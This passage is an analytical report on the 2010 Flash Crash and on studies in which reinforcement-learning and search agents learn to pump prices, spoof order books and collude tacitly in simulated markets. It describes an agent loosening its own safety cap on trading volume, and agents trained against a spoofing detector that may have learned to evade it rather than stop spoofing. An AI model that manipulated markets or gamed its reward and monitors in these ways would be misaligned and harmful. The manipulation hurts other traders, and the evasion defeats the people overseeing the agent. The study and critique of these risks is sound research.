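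The fastest traders seem to have kept to their usual pattern during the plunge, while the slower ones stopped cushioning the fall. The conclusion about the fastest traders is uncertain, because the plunge lasted under 14 minutes and the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a change of 40% in either direction. Even an unchanged pattern can do more harm in a thin market. Shortly before the halt, High Frequency Traders sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and the price fell significantly further, though a sale of that size would hardly have mattered on an ordinary day.

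Kirilenko and colleagues softened their assessment of these firms over the years. In a 2011 draft, they concluded that the firms did not trigger the crash but made it worse. In a 2014 draft, they wrote that the firms "contributed" to it. The abstract of the final version reports only that the firms' trading pattern did not change.

### The dispute over causes

The staff findings treated the sell program as central to the crash, though CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*, concluded from them that there was "no one culprit". The exchange operator, CME Group (2010), objected to the findings, calling the order a legitimate hedge and noting that its 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of that day's volume. In the three and a half minutes before the low, when prices fell fastest, the program accounted for less than 5% of sales. It sold more than half of its contracts after the market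 had started to recover.

The 1.3% figure understates the program's effect, because total volume counts a contract again each time it changes hands. The program sold about 35,000 contracts during the fall, nearly the same as the 33,944 by which investors' sales exceeded their purchases. Without the program, and if everyone else had behaved the same, those sales and purchases would have roughly balanced.

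The 5% figure is harder to dismiss. CME Group had an interest in defending its market and its customer, but its figures are specific and regulators could check them. Its five-minute volumes suggest that about 175,000 contracts traded in those three and a half minutes, so the program sold at most about 8,700, or 2,500 a minute. Its target was then well above 4,000 a minute. By the same arithmetic, it must have sold close to 9% of volume in the first ten minutes and then fallen behind. One possible reason is that about half of its sell orders were limit orders, as Menkveld and Yueshen found, and these go unfilled when the market drops below their price. The loop may therefore have sped up the program's orders more than its completed sales, though unfilled offers can still push prices down.

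The recovery is also evidence against blaming the program alone. The program sold its remaining 40,000 contracts in about seven minutes, faster than it had sold while the price was falling, yet the price rose because buyers had returned.

*The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, by Menkveld and Yueshen, suggests that so few buyers had been there before because arbitrageurs had stopped trading between the E-mini and SPY, a fund whose shares also track the S&P 500. When the E-mini becomes cheaper than SPY, arbitrageurs normally buy the futures and sell the fund, which passes some of the selling to the much larger pool of investors in shares. Without that trading, a large seller of futures has to rely on whoever is bidding in that one market. Menkveld and Yueshen found signs that this happened, and showed that it can be extremely costly for the seller.

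This would explain how an order that the market had absorbed before could overwhelm it on 6 May. It does not explain why the arbitrageurs withdrew, and the authors call the evidence suggestive. Duffy had told the Senate that the E-mini and SPY moved "virtually in tandem" until the halt, so any break before then must have been brief or small. The link had clearly worked earlier in the decline, since selling in futures reached the share market through it.

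### Navinder Sarao

In April 2015, US prosecutors alleged that a manipulator had also contributed to the crash. At the request of the United States, British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in west London. Sarao had used a spoofing program that a person had designed. It placed several large sell orders a few price levels above the best offer and moved them as the market moved, so that other traders could see the orders but they would rarely be filled.

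The CFTC alleged that on 6 May Sarao's program ran for more than two hours before the plunge and kept sell orders for roughly 3,500 contracts, worth close to $200 million, in the order book. Sarao pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing in November 2016. In January 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced him to a year of home confinement. He had already spent four months in a British prison.

The allegations came as a surprise because earlier reviews had found no such conduct. In May 2010 Duffy told the Senate that CME's staff had seen no evidence of improper trading. The *New York Times*, as quoted by Mother Jones (2010), reported that the staff findings ruled out manipulation as the cause. After the arrest, CME Group (2015) repeated that the futures market had not caused the crash.

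Sarao's orders could have made buyers more cautious, which would help explain why the order book was thin before the plunge, but they do not explain the plunge's timing. He used his spoofing program on hundreds of other days without a crash, and by the prosecutors' account he switched it off at about 2:40, five minutes before the low. His fake orders were about a tenth of what the sell program sold during the fall. His guilty plea establishes that he spoofed the market, but not how much his spoofing affected it that afternoon.

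Most plausibly, the sell program was a large part of the cause in a market that was already fragile, and the volume target made its pace worse, at least until the final minutes. Nobody can rerun the afternoon without the program or without Sarao, so how much each contributed is a matter of judgement.

### If a learning agent had worked the order

A learning agent might have done better or worse than the 2010 program, depending on its reward. If the reward measured how closely its sales tracked 9% of volume, training would push it to behave the same way. It would lose reward whenever its limit orders went unfilled in a falling market, so it might learn to use market orders instead and drive the price down faster.

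If the agent were rewarded for its selling price relative to the arrival price, each contract sold 40 points below the arrival price would reduce its reward by $2,000, so it would have a reason to slow down as buyers disappeared. But it could learn to do this only in a simulator whose buyers withdrew as it sold. Recorded volume and prices do not respond to the agent's trades, so the feedback loop would never appear in training on recorded data.

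A variant of this case would be reward exploitation. Suppose that, as a safety limit, a firm caps an agent's sales at 9% of recent volume, but rewards it for finishing early. The agent can loosen its own limit by raising volume, for instance by selling bursts of contracts that high-frequency firms then trade among themselves. The 2010 program was not rewarded for finishing sooner, so it had no incentive to do this.

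## An agent that learns to pump and dump

In a pump and dump, a trader buys to push a price up and then sells at the raised price. The shareholder in the earlier paper-profit example gained nothing this way, because selling moved the price down as far as buying had moved it up. The trade is profitable if purchases move the price more than sales do, or if other traders join in the buying. Researchers have trained agents in simulated markets of both kinds, and in both, the agents bought first and later sold at a profit.

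*Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) studies the first kind. Its market model has no other traders, only a formula for how orders move the price.

### Why small purchases and large sales can pay

In their formula, permanent impact is concave, so an order nine times as large moves the price by less than nine times as much. Suppose an order for 100 shares moves the price by 1 cent, an order for 900 moves it by 3 cents, and each order trades at the price that results from it. An agent buys 100 shares nine times, which raises the price from $100.00 to $100.09, and pays $100.05 per share on average. It then sells all 900 shares in one order, which lowers the price to $100.06, and earns 1 cent per share, or $9. The price stays 6 cents above its starting point although the agent no longer owns any shares.

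With linear impact, the sale would have taken the price back to $100.00 and the agent would have lost $45.

The model has $T$ steps, and the agent trades an amount $v_t$ at each one, positive for a purchase and negative for a sale. The market price $S_t$ and the price the agent gets, $\tilde S_t$, are

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + f(v_t) + \sigma \xi_t, \qquad \tilde S_t = S_{t-1} + \kappa v_t, \qquad f(v) = \theta\,\text{sign}(v)\,|v|^{\delta}$$

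- $f(v)$ is the permanent impact. It is concave when $\delta$ is below 1.
- $\theta$ sets the size of the permanent impact.
- $\kappa$ sets the temporary impact, an extra cost that affects only the current trade.
- $\sigma \xi_t$ is random price movement, with $\sigma$ the volatility per step.

The agent must start and end with no shares, which makes its trades a round trip. If $q_t$ is its holding after step $t$, the expected final cash is

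$$E[X_T] = \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} q_t\, f(v_t) - \kappa \sum_{t=1}^{T} v_t^2$$

The first sum is the total gain on the agent's holding each time its purchases push the price up, minus the total loss each time its sales push the price down. The second is the cost of temporary impact. Buying in small orders makes the gains large relative to the amount bought, and selling in a few large orders keeps the losses small.

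With the paper's parameters ($T$ = 21, $\delta$ = 0.1, $\theta$ = 0.0001 and $\kappa$ = 0.0003), an agent limited to one buying speed and one selling speed does best by buying about 0.184 (arbitrary) units a step for 18 steps and selling about 1.10 units a step for the last three. Each purchase raises the price by 0.000084, so the 18 together raise it by 0.00152. Each sale is six times as large as a purchase but lowers the price by only 0.000101. After temporary costs, the agent pays an average of 0.00077 above the starting price and sells at an average of 0.00109 above it, for an expected profit of 0.00104 on 3.3 units.

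That profit depends on generous assumptions. The model has no gap between bid and offer, and a gap of 0.00032 would wipe out the profit. An exponent of 0.1 is also very low. *A fully consistent, minimal model for non-linear market impact* (Donier, Bonart and colleagues, 2014) reports that the impact of large orders grows roughly with the square root of their size, an exponent of 0.5. With $\delta$ = 0.5 and everything else unchanged, the best two-speed plan earns about 0.00006, roughly a nineteenth as much.

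### The learning experiment

Tsaknaki and colleagues trained an agent that did not know these equations. At each step it saw only its holding, the time and the price. It learned with deep deterministic policy gradient, a method that uses two neural networks. One network chooses how much to trade, and the other estimates the long-run reward of that choice, much as Q-learning does. At first the agent bought and sold erratically. By the end of 500 training episodes, it bought over the first 20 steps and sold everything at the last step.

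Its rival was given the form of the equations but had to estimate $\theta$, $\kappa$ and $\delta$ from 500 or 5,000 simulated orders, using a method based on the one in *Direct Estimation of Equity Market Impact* (Almgren, Thum and colleagues, 2005). An optimiser then computed the best round trip for the estimated market. The researchers also ran two plans based on the true parameters: the two-speed plan above and one that could trade a different amount at every step.

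The researchers tested each plan in 1,000 new simulations at three volatility levels. The table gives the average final cash in units of 0.0001. In the first three rows, the number in brackets is the p-value, the probability of an average at least this far from zero if the true average were zero. For the fitted models, they repeated the whole procedure 100 times, and the number in brackets shows how often the result differed significantly from zero.

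| Method | σ = 0.002 | σ = 0.003 | σ = 0.0168 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two speeds, true parameters | 13 (0.01) | 14 (0.07) | 32 (0.48) |
| Any speeds, true parameters | 23 (0.02) | 25 (0.11) | 48 (0.58) |
| Learning agent, 500 episodes | 5 (0.001) | 5 (0.01) | 11 (0.40) |
| Fitted model, 500 orders | −1,071 (54%) | −2,562 (34%) | −5,942 (46%) |
| Fitted model, 5,000 orders | 13 (36%) | 1 (5%) | −4,082 (33%) |

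At the highest volatility, which the researchers derived from Microsoft's share price in April 2018, no method made a significant profit. Higher volatility does not change a fixed plan's average profit, but it makes that profit harder to detect. The two-speed plan has an expected profit of about 10 in every column, so the 32 is mostly luck. At the highest volatility, its profit typically varied between runs by about 140 times the expected profit. It would take roughly 77,000 runs, rather than 1,000, for the expected profit to reach two standard errors.

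But that level may be too high. The researchers calculated the volatility over a whole order, but the price equation applies it at each of the 21 steps. Spreading it over the order would give about 0.0037 a step, close to the middle level. They also scaled $\theta$ and $\kappa$ to the whole-order figure, so it is hard to say which column is most realistic.

The agent did best against its rival at the middle level, where it was the only method with a significant profit. The paper's text also describes the profits of the two-speed plan and the model fitted to 5,000 orders as significant there. But its table gives a p-value of 0.07 for the two-speed plan, and the fitted model's profit differed significantly from zero in only 5% of repeats, about what chance would produce. At the lowest level, that model earned more than the agent.

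The fitted models probably lost so much because some estimates understated the cost of trading, which led the optimiser to place enormous orders. A more careful trader would place smaller orders to allow for errors in the estimates. The agent also had the advantage of practising round trips, while the models were fitted only to orders in one direction. The experiment fairly demonstrates that learning can work with little data, but it tested the agent against a weak opponent.

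### How much the agent discovered

The researchers gave the price no trend and required the agent to end with no shares, so it could expect to profit only by moving the price. It never had to choose between manipulation and an honest way to make money.

The reward helped too. Buying should reduce the agent's cash, but the paper prints the reward at each step as

$$r_t = S_t v_t - \kappa v_t^2$$

This formula counts money spent on shares as a gain. Suppose a share costs $100 throughout, and the agent buys one at the first step. Its score rises by about 100. The forced sale 20 steps later subtracts 100, but the discount factor of 0.99 reduces this to about 82. The agent's score ends up about 18 higher, although it has made no money. It would therefore have a reason to buy early even if its orders didn't affect the price.

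Tsaknaki and colleagues acknowledge that this formula favours buying at each step. When they reversed the sign of its first term, which makes it match the real cash flow, the agent sold over the early steps instead. In this model, selling slowly and buying back all at once is just as profitable as buying slowly and selling all at once, so both agents could make money. But in both cases the sign of the first term determined the direction of the early trades, and the rule against ending with a position forced the final trade in the opposite direction.

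The reward does not explain why the agent's trades were so small. At any ordinary share price, the reward under the printed formula is highest when the agent buys the limit of 15 units a step, and an agent that did so would lose about 28. The variation in the agent's results suggests that it bought only about 0.05 units a step. An agent that buys evenly for 20 steps and then sells everything makes an expected profit if it buys less than 0.137 units a step, and this profit peaks at about 0.0005 when it buys 0.07 units a step. So the agent's trades were in the profitable range, and its average profit was close to the maximum.

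This may be the part the agent learned, or it may be a side effect of some detail of the training. Running the same experiment with linear impact would help to tell which, but the paper does not report doing so. If the agent still bought for 20 steps and sold at the end, concave impact would not explain its plan.

### Pumping a market of trend followers

Mizuta (2020), in *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?*, found a similar pattern earlier, with a different method and a different source of profit. His market contained 900 simulated traders who placed orders based on how far the price was from a fixed fundamental value of 10,000, how it had recently moved, and chance. Because they partly followed trends, a rise in the price could lead them to buy.

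A genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection, looked for the most profitable way to trade in this market. It started with 10,000 random lists of 800 actions, each of which was to buy one share, sell one share or do nothing. It tested every list in the simulated market, kept the 400 that earned most, and replaced many of the others with combinations of these. It also made random changes to all but the best 400. After 1,500 generations and 15 million simulations, the best list had the following pattern:

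1. It bought heavily at the start and pushed the price up.
2. It then bought much less, but the trend followers kept the price rising, even above the fundamental value.
3. It sold its shares at the higher prices.

At the end, Mizuta valued any unsold shares at their fundamental value rather than the market price, so the algorithm could not profit from a high market price without selling. It could also have made money without manipulating the price. When he ran the same search on recorded prices that did not respond to the orders, the best list bought shares while they were below the fundamental value.

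This makes Mizuta's result better evidence that a search for profit can arrive at a pump and dump without anyone suggesting it. But the algorithm found a fixed list of trades that could not respond to new conditions. Every simulation used the same random numbers, so the other traders behaved identically unless the list's orders changed the market. Mizuta ran the search only once, and says one run shows that manipulation is possible but not how easily an algorithm would find it. He also gave trends, on average, 100 times the weight of the fundamental value in his traders' forecasts, which made the price unusually easy to pump.

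### Markets where round trips cannot pay

*Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage* (Huberman and Stanzl, 2004) defines price manipulation as a round trip with a positive expected profit. It proves that if permanent impact follows the same rule at every step, it must be linear to exclude such profits. If one order for several shares moves the price more than ordering them one at a time, a trader can profit by buying in large orders and selling one share at a time. If it moves the price less, the trader can profit by buying one share at a time and selling in large orders, as in the example with 900 shares. With linear impact, selling the shares lowers the price exactly as much as buying them raised it, however the trader splits the orders.

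With such an opportunity, a trader who keeps trading can increase expected profit without limit, and faster than risk. Huberman and Stanzl therefore regard a market that allows this as unworkable. They conclude that empirical studies showing non-linear permanent price impact either imply that manipulation is possible or leave something out, such as changes in impact over time.

Gatheral (2010), in *No-dynamic-arbitrage and market impact*, extended the argument to impact that fades. If impact fades exponentially, as is commonly assumed, only linear impact rules out profitable round trips. He also gave conditions for other patterns of decay, but *Cross-impact and no-dynamic-arbitrage* (2016) cites later work that found profitable round trips in models that met them.

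This leaves a puzzle, because the measured impact of large orders is concave. Guéant (2013), in *Permanent market impact can be nonlinear*, resolves it by letting each trade's impact depend on how much the trader has already bought or sold. In the example with 900 shares, the ninth purchase of 100 then moves the price less than the first. Together, the nine purchases raise the price by 3 cents rather than 9, and selling the shares lowers it back through the same prices, so the round trip earns nothing before trading costs. Donier and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a model of buyers and sellers waiting to trade, which reproduces the square-root pattern but allows no profitable round trips.

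The agent therefore profits in Tsaknaki and colleagues' model because the model treats every small order as if it were the agent's first. In a real market, other traders may notice a run of purchases and adjust. An agent trained on a formula that ignores this reaction could learn to exploit a flaw in its simulator rather than a weakness in the market.

Round trips could still be profitable in real markets despite the proofs, because price impact can vary over time. Huberman and Stanzl give an example in which the price starts at 10 and each share bought raises it by 1, so a trader buys one share at 11 and another at 12. The market then becomes deep enough to absorb any sale without the price moving, and the trader sells both shares at 12 for a profit of 1. *Market Impact in a Latent Order Book* (2018) suggests that this might work in practice for a trader who buys euros with dollars during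 Tokyo hours, when trading is thin, and sells them when London or New York is open.

The proof for linear impact also assumes that other traders' orders are independent of the manipulator's. Mizuta's trend followers break this assumption because they buy when earlier purchases have raised the price. A developer can therefore choose an impact formula that rules out profitable round trips, add realistic trend followers to the simulator, and find that the agent can still profit from a pump and dump.

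## An agent that learns to spoof

Spoofing can move a price at almost no cost, whereas a pump and dump requires the agent to buy enough shares to push the price up. To spoof, an agent that already owns shares posts a large bid just below the best bid. Traders who read the order book mistake it for real demand and raise their own bids. The agent sells to them and cancels the large bid. The agent's main risk is that someone sells to the large bid before the agent cancels it.

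*Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) described spoofing in terms of reinforcement learning. But its trader moved around a small grid of portfolios and could choose ready-made manipulative actions. The model could therefore show when spoofing is profitable, but not whether an agent would learn to spoof by combining ordinary orders. *Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) tested this in a simulated stock market.

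### Byrd's market, agent and detector

The market had 500 traders who placed random orders around a private estimate of the share's value, 500 value traders who traded whenever the price strayed from their estimate, and ten fast traders who predicted the next price move from the order book. Only these ten reacted directly to a misleading bid. The learning agent's messages reached the exchange much faster than theirs, in 33 nanoseconds compared with at least 21 microseconds.

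The agent used Q-learning and saw the market as up to seven yes-or-no answers. They covered whether it owned shares and had bought them cheaply, whether it could now buy at a reasonable price or sell at its target profit, whether its loss had passed a limit, whether it had unfilled orders, and whether the market had moved since it placed them. It could take six actions:

- buy a set number of shares at once
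- post a bid slightly below the current price
- sell everything it owned
- cancel its unfilled orders
- cancel its bid and post a new one near the current price
- do nothing

The agent's reward was its profit or loss in dollars when it sold its shares, minus a small fee for each message it sent to the exchange. Because the reward counted only realised profit, the agent could not increase it just by pushing up the value of shares it still held.

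None of these actions is a spoof in itself, so the agent had to discover the sequence that produces one. But Byrd had first checked, with fixed rules, that a trader could spoof profitably using these actions. The fifth action is also what a spoofer needs to keep a misleading bid close to the price without letting it trade.

To build a spoofing detector, Byrd wrote a spoofing program, ran it in the same market, and recorded every trader's actions. A neural network then learned to distinguish the program's sequences of 20 actions from those of other traders. It used only whether each action was an order or a cancellation and whether it concerned buying or selling, and it gave each sequence a score between 0 and 1. On roughly 522,000 test sequences, it missed one case of spoofing and raised 36 false alarms. This result is less impressive than it sounds because every example of spoofing came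 from variations of one program.

### What the agents earned and who paid

Byrd trained each agent for ten simulated days, tested it for ten more, and repeated this ten times. One agent could only buy immediately, sell or do nothing. It earned an average of $405 a day, and the detector flagged no spoofing. The agent with the full set of actions earned $61,764 a day, and its average score from the detector was 0.755. The table compares both agents with traders that follow fixed rules, in average dollars per day for each trader.

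| Agent in the market | Spoofing score | Agent's profit | Fastest order-book trader | Other order-book traders | Value traders | Random traders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest rules | 0.000 | 517 | 1,985 | −1,654 | −30 | 55 |
| Restricted learner | 0.000 | 405 | 2,123 | −1,776 | −32 | 59 |
| Spoofing rules | 0.842 | 48,627 | −14,827 | −158,853 | 531 | 2,261 |
| Unrestricted learner | 0.755 | 61,764 | −214,718 | −756,587 | 3,413 | 10,510 |

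The unrestricted learner's earnings depend on the size of its bids, which Byrd set. The table shows results for bids of 2,500 shares. The agent earned $23,644 a day with bids of 750 shares and $120,997 with bids of 1,500. A larger bid misleads other traders more, but it also costs the agent more if it is filled. Byrd suspects that unintended fills caused the agent's rare but catastrophic losses.

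Gains and losses across the market add up to roughly zero, so the table also shows who gained the money that others lost. With the unrestricted learner in the market, the ten order-book traders together lost about $7.0 million a day. The random traders gained about $5.3 million of this and the value traders $1.7 million, while the learner gained less than 1%.

Byrd suggests that these two groups gained because the order-book traders had been exploiting them and no longer could. That explains very little of the gain, because the order-book traders were already losing about $14,000 a day as a group with the restricted learner in the market. More likely, the misled traders bought too high and sold too low, and whoever traded with them benefited.

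The dollar amounts are weak evidence about real markets because Byrd's order-book traders follow the same rule every day, however much they lose. A real firm would soon change its strategy or stop trading.

### Training the agent against the detector

Byrd then used the detector to discourage spoofing in two ways. One method scales the reward. When the agent sells at a profit $r$, the detector scores its last 20 actions, and the agent receives

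$$r' = r\,(1-\Theta)$$

where $\Theta$ is the score. A profit of $1,000 with a score of 0.9 counts as only $100.

The other method, re-ranking, leaves the reward alone and changes how the agent picks its actions. The agent chooses at random, but favours actions with higher estimates. Before each choice, the detector scores the sequence that each possible action would complete, and the probability of choosing action $a$ becomes

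$$P(a\mid s) = \frac{e^{\,Q(s,a)\,[1-\Theta(a)]}}{\sum_j e^{\,Q(s,j)\,[1-\Theta(j)]}}$$

Suppose an honest action has an estimate of 2 and a score of 0, and a spoofing action has an estimate of 4 and a score of 0.75. Without the detector, the agent would spoof 88% of the time. With the detector, the spoofing action's estimate counts as 4 × 0.25 = 1, and the agent would spoof 27% of the time.

With scaled rewards, the agent earned $19,987 a day and had an average score of 0.072. With re-ranking, it earned $21,871 a day and had an average score of 0.043. The catastrophic losses disappeared in both cases. Byrd concludes that the agents stayed highly profitable without learning to spoof.

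Both formulas have weaknesses. Scaling can shrink the profit from spoofing but never turns it into a loss. If the unrestricted learner's average score applied evenly to its profit, spoofing would still bring a reward of about $15,100 a day, 37 times what the restricted learner earned. (The discount would be larger if most of the profit came when the score was close to 1.)

A fine can remove an agent's incentive to spoof. In Martínez-Miranda and colleagues' grid, reaching the target portfolio earned a reward of 1 and an ordinary move carried a penalty of 1. When they raised the penalty for manipulative actions to as much as 4.53, spoofing disappeared from the best plan. Making manipulation unreliable was less effective, because some manipulative actions were still among the best choices even when manipulation had only a 10% chance of working.

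Re-ranking can backfire when estimates are negative. If the agent estimates −1 for the honest action and −2 for spoofing, a score of 0.75 turns the −2 into −0.5 and raises the probability of spoofing from 27% to 62%. This may be rare in an agent that usually makes money. Re-ranking also doesn't lower the agent's estimate of what spoofing earns, so the agent would presumably spoof again if the firm switched the detector off.

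### Less spoofing, or less detectable spoofing?

Byrd used the same detector to train the agents and to grade them, so a low score could mean that they stopped spoofing or that they stopped matching the detector's pattern. The order-book traders' losses are a check that doesn't depend on the detector. With the honest rules in the market, each of the nine slower traders lost $1,654 a day. With the agents trained against the detector, each of these traders lost about $84,000 a day under re-ranking and $86,000 under scaled rewards, roughly 50 times as much. This was more than half of what they lost to the spoofing rules. The agents earned about 40 times as much as the honest rules.

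In Byrd's defence, an agent that can post and cancel bids has honest opportunities that the restricted learner lacks. A large bid meant to be filled also tilts the order book, and Byrd's order-book traders would react to it in the same way. So the losses are strong evidence that the agents still distorted the order book, but they don't prove that the bids were spoofs.

The agents may simply have spoofed less often. With scaled rewards, both the spoofing score and the slower traders' losses fell to about a tenth of their level with the unrestricted learner, as one would expect if the agent spoofed in the same way but a tenth as often. With re-ranking, the score fell further, to about 6%, but the losses fell only to 11%, so the agent may have found ways to mislead traders that the detector didn't recognise.

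Byrd equates spoofing with a high score, and warns that this kind of training can only inhibit behaviour that the detector recognises. He also cites an experiment in which a spoofing agent learned to avoid detection by disguising itself as a market maker. A more direct test would be to hide the agent's unfilled bids from the other traders and change nothing else. If most of the agent's profit disappeared, that profit came from other traders' reactions to those bids.

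Cutting the victims' losses by almost 90% is a real improvement, but the results don't support the claim that the agents learned not to spoof.

*From Single to Multi-Agent AI Traders* (Warlick, 2024) briefly summarizes a student project, supervised by Byrd, that repeated the experiment with deep learning. The new agent used a neural network to read prices directly instead of through yes-or-no answers. It also learned to spoof when it could place and cancel limit orders, but it often learned to profit without spoofing. The summary doesn't report how often each outcome occurred. Warlick suggests that the network picked up other patterns, such as the habits of the simulated market maker. If so, Byrd's agent may have spoofed partly because its coarse view of the market kept it from finding other ways to make money.

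### A market maker that spoofs to manage its inventory

Byrd's agent spoofs to sell at a higher price. A market maker might do it to sell sooner. Market makers accumulate shares as they trade, and those shares may lose value. Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, in *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, model a market maker whose reward at each step is

$$u = \Delta W - \alpha q^2$$

- $\Delta W$ is the change in the market maker's wealth.
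- $q$ is its inventory, the number of units it holds after the step (negative if it has sold more than it owned).
- $\alpha$ is its inventory aversion. A higher value means a larger penalty for holding a position.

At each step, the agent can post a small or large limit order at the best bid or offer, send a market order, or do nothing. Large orders expire before the next step. Cartea and colleagues count it as spoofing when the agent posts a large limit order on one side and then, at the next step, a limit order on the other.

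This can pay because a limit order's chance of trading depends on the balance of the order book. The researchers call the book buy-heavy when the best bid is for more than twice as many shares as the best offer, and sell-heavy in the opposite case. For Cisco shares in April 2023, they estimated these chances of a limit order trading within five seconds:

| | Sell-heavy | Neutral | Buy-heavy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
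| Offer to sell | 6.7% | 10.1% | 17.7% |
| Bid to buy | 18.5% | 10.3% | 7.1% |

Suppose the market maker wants to sell and the book is sell-heavy. If the book stays that way, at least one of two ordinary offers in a row has a 13% chance of trading. If the market maker posts a large bid first, the book in the model turns buy-heavy, and a single offer at the next step has a 17.7% chance of trading. However, the large bid itself trades 18.5% of the time, which leaves the market maker with more to sell.

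Having its large bid filled isn't always bad for the market maker. It has bought at the bid and can now sell at the offer, in a book that its own order has made buy-heavy. In an example with Amazon data, spoofing was profitable only when the market maker wanted the large bid to be filled. With Cisco data, it could also be profitable when the market maker wanted the bid to go unfilled. A definition of spoofing that requires an intent to cancel would miss the Amazon case.

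The main result is a test that anyone can run on order book data. For some levels of inventory aversion, an algorithm that finds the best strategy will spoof if:

- offers fill more easily as the book becomes more buy-heavy, and bids as it becomes more sell-heavy
- offers fill more easily than bids in a buy-heavy book, and bids more easily than offers in a sell-heavy one
- a large order reliably tilts the book

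Cartea and colleagues report that the conditions on filling held for all six Nasdaq stocks they examined, whether the market maker acted every five seconds, every second or every half-second. The condition on tilting is an assumption. When they relaxed it, the result for most of the stocks still held even if large orders failed to tilt the book 20% to 50% of the time, depending on the stock. For Cisco and Intel, the highest failure rate at which it held was between 4% and 20%.

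Market makers who tolerate more inventory spoof more, because an unwanted purchase bothers them less. For a market maker with $q$ units to sell, spoofing never pays if $\alpha$ is above

$$\bar\alpha = \frac{(p_b - p_a)\,\vartheta/2 + \vartheta/m}{p_a(2q-1) + p_b(2q+1)}$$

where $\vartheta$ is the gap between bid and offer, $p_b$ and $p_a$ are the chances that a bid and an offer trade, and $m$ is the smallest probability of the book moving from one state to another. Both terms in the numerator contain $\vartheta$, so halving the gap halves this ceiling if the probabilities stay the same. With no gap, the algorithm would not spoof at all, since it could sell at once with a market order for free.

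Exchanges could therefore try to discourage spoofing by narrowing the gap. Cisco and Intel nearly always traded with a gap of one tick, the smallest price step allowed, so a smaller tick might help. But a smaller tick would probably also change the chances of trading, and the model doesn't predict how.

The model has no trading fees. A fee on filled limit orders would reduce the profit from the round trips, while the rebates that some exchanges pay for such orders would increase it. A cancellation fee would target the misleading order, but it would have to be substantial, because Byrd's agent paid a small fee for every message and still spoofed.

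Cartea and colleagues mostly assume that the algorithm finds the best strategy, rather than watching one learn it. They also assume that at most one unit of a large order can trade. The second assumption rules out the kind of accident that may have caused Byrd's agent's worst losses, so it probably makes spoofing look too attractive.

In a version with two market makers, both do use Q-learning, but they start from a strategy that already spoofs. In one case, with Cisco data and half-second steps, both have four units to sell. After they learn together, one stops spoofing, while the other spoofs about 15 times in 50 steps. The one that stopped can still sell into the buy-heavy book that the other creates.

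According to the paper, both market makers spoof less in this situation than they would alone. But the figures for market makers trading alone seem to be in the wrong columns, because the same market maker, with the same four units, has 9.55 spoofs in one place and 7.73 in another. If the figures are rearranged so that they agree, the market maker that kept spoofing did so about 8 times when alone, so learning alongside the other nearly doubled its spoofing.

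### Traders who learn from the order book

Byrd's order-book traders could not change their strategy. Wang and Wellman (2017), in *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, simulated markets of 28 or 65 traders and looked for the mix of strategies at which no trader would gain by switching. Some strategies ignored the order book. Others used recent orders to estimate the chance that a bid or offer at each price would trade, then picked the price with the highest expected gain. Without a spoofer, most versions of the market settled on a mix that included these order-book learners. When the learners were present, traders generally gained more in total, and prices were closer to the share's true value.

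Wang and Wellman then added a spoofer that followed fixed rules. It kept a bid for 200 units one tick below the best bid, in markets where each side of the book normally held about 12 or 30 units. They compared 20,000 pairs of runs that were identical except for the spoofer. Spoofing raised prices, and the order-book learners lost money. The traders who ignored the order book gained, but by less than the learners lost.

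The spoofer's gain was small. A trader who bought low, waited and sold high earned 201.8 on average in the smaller markets without spoofing and 206.1 with it, about 2% more. In the larger markets, the profit rose from 46.3 to 50.5, or 9%. By contrast, Byrd's unrestricted learner earned about 150 times as much as the restricted one. One likely reason for the difference is that Byrd's agent could spoof repeatedly all day against fast traders who never adapted, while Wang and Wellman's trader bought and sold only once. How profitable spoofing is in a simulation depends heavily on which victims the researcher includes.

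When the traders could choose their strategies again with the spoofer present, generally fewer of them used the order book. In most versions some still did, because the information was worth more to them than they lost to spoofing, so the spoofer could still mislead them.

In *The Effect of Liquidity on the Spoofability of Financial Markets*, Gu, Wang and colleagues added a market maker to a similar simulation and varied how many orders it kept close to the share's true value. They built the misleading bid into the spoofer's strategy and let a learning agent choose only the price at which to sell, so the agent did not discover spoofing for itself.

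Spoofing was much less profitable in liquid markets, where many orders sat near the true value, and it harmed the order-book learners less. The most profitable offer price was 10 ticks above the estimated value in the most liquid market, compared with 140 ticks in the least liquid market.

The learners' method explains why. To estimate the chance that a bid at some price would trade, they divide the number of recent favourable signs by the total number of favourable signs and failures. The favourable signs are bids at that price or lower that traded, and offers at that price or lower. The failures are bids at that price or higher that didn't trade. With six favourable signs and two failures, the estimate is 75%. If a large misleading bid adds 20 failures, the estimate drops to 21%, so the learner bids higher. If a market maker has also posted 14 offers at or below that price, the estimate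 rises back to 48%. These offers also compete with the spoofer's own offer, which forces the spoofer to sell for less.

Cartea and colleagues' result about the bid-offer gap is consistent with this, since liquid markets have narrow gaps. Evidence from real markets is more mixed. Of two studies they cite, one found that spoofers in Korea favoured smaller companies, and the other that those in Taiwan's futures market favoured high trading volume. Navinder Sarao spoofed the E-mini, one of the world's busiest futures contracts.

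Speed may be part of the explanation. When Gu and colleagues let the spoofer update its orders about three times as often, its profit rose by 34.5% in the most liquid market but only 12.6% in the least liquid. Liquidity reduces the profit on each spoof, but a fast program can spoof many times.

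## Agents that learn to collude without communicating

Agents can also profit from tacit collusion, in which traders keep profits above the competitive level without any agreement or communication. If every agent in a small group trades less aggressively than it would under competition, prices stay favourable for all of them.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found that Q-learning agents in a simulated market learned to collude without communicating, in two ways. When prices were easy to read, the agents punished each other for trading too much. When prices were noisy, they wrongly learned that large orders were a bad idea.

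### Why restraint pays

In each period, the simulated market trades a new contract that expires at the end of the period, much like an option on its last day. Four kinds of trader take part:

- Two informed speculators know exactly what the contract will pay. They stand for trading firms with very good forecasts.
- Noise traders buy or sell at random, for reasons unrelated to the contract's value.
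- Information-insensitive investors know only what such contracts pay on average. They sell when the price is above that average and buy when it is below, without asking what the price might reveal.
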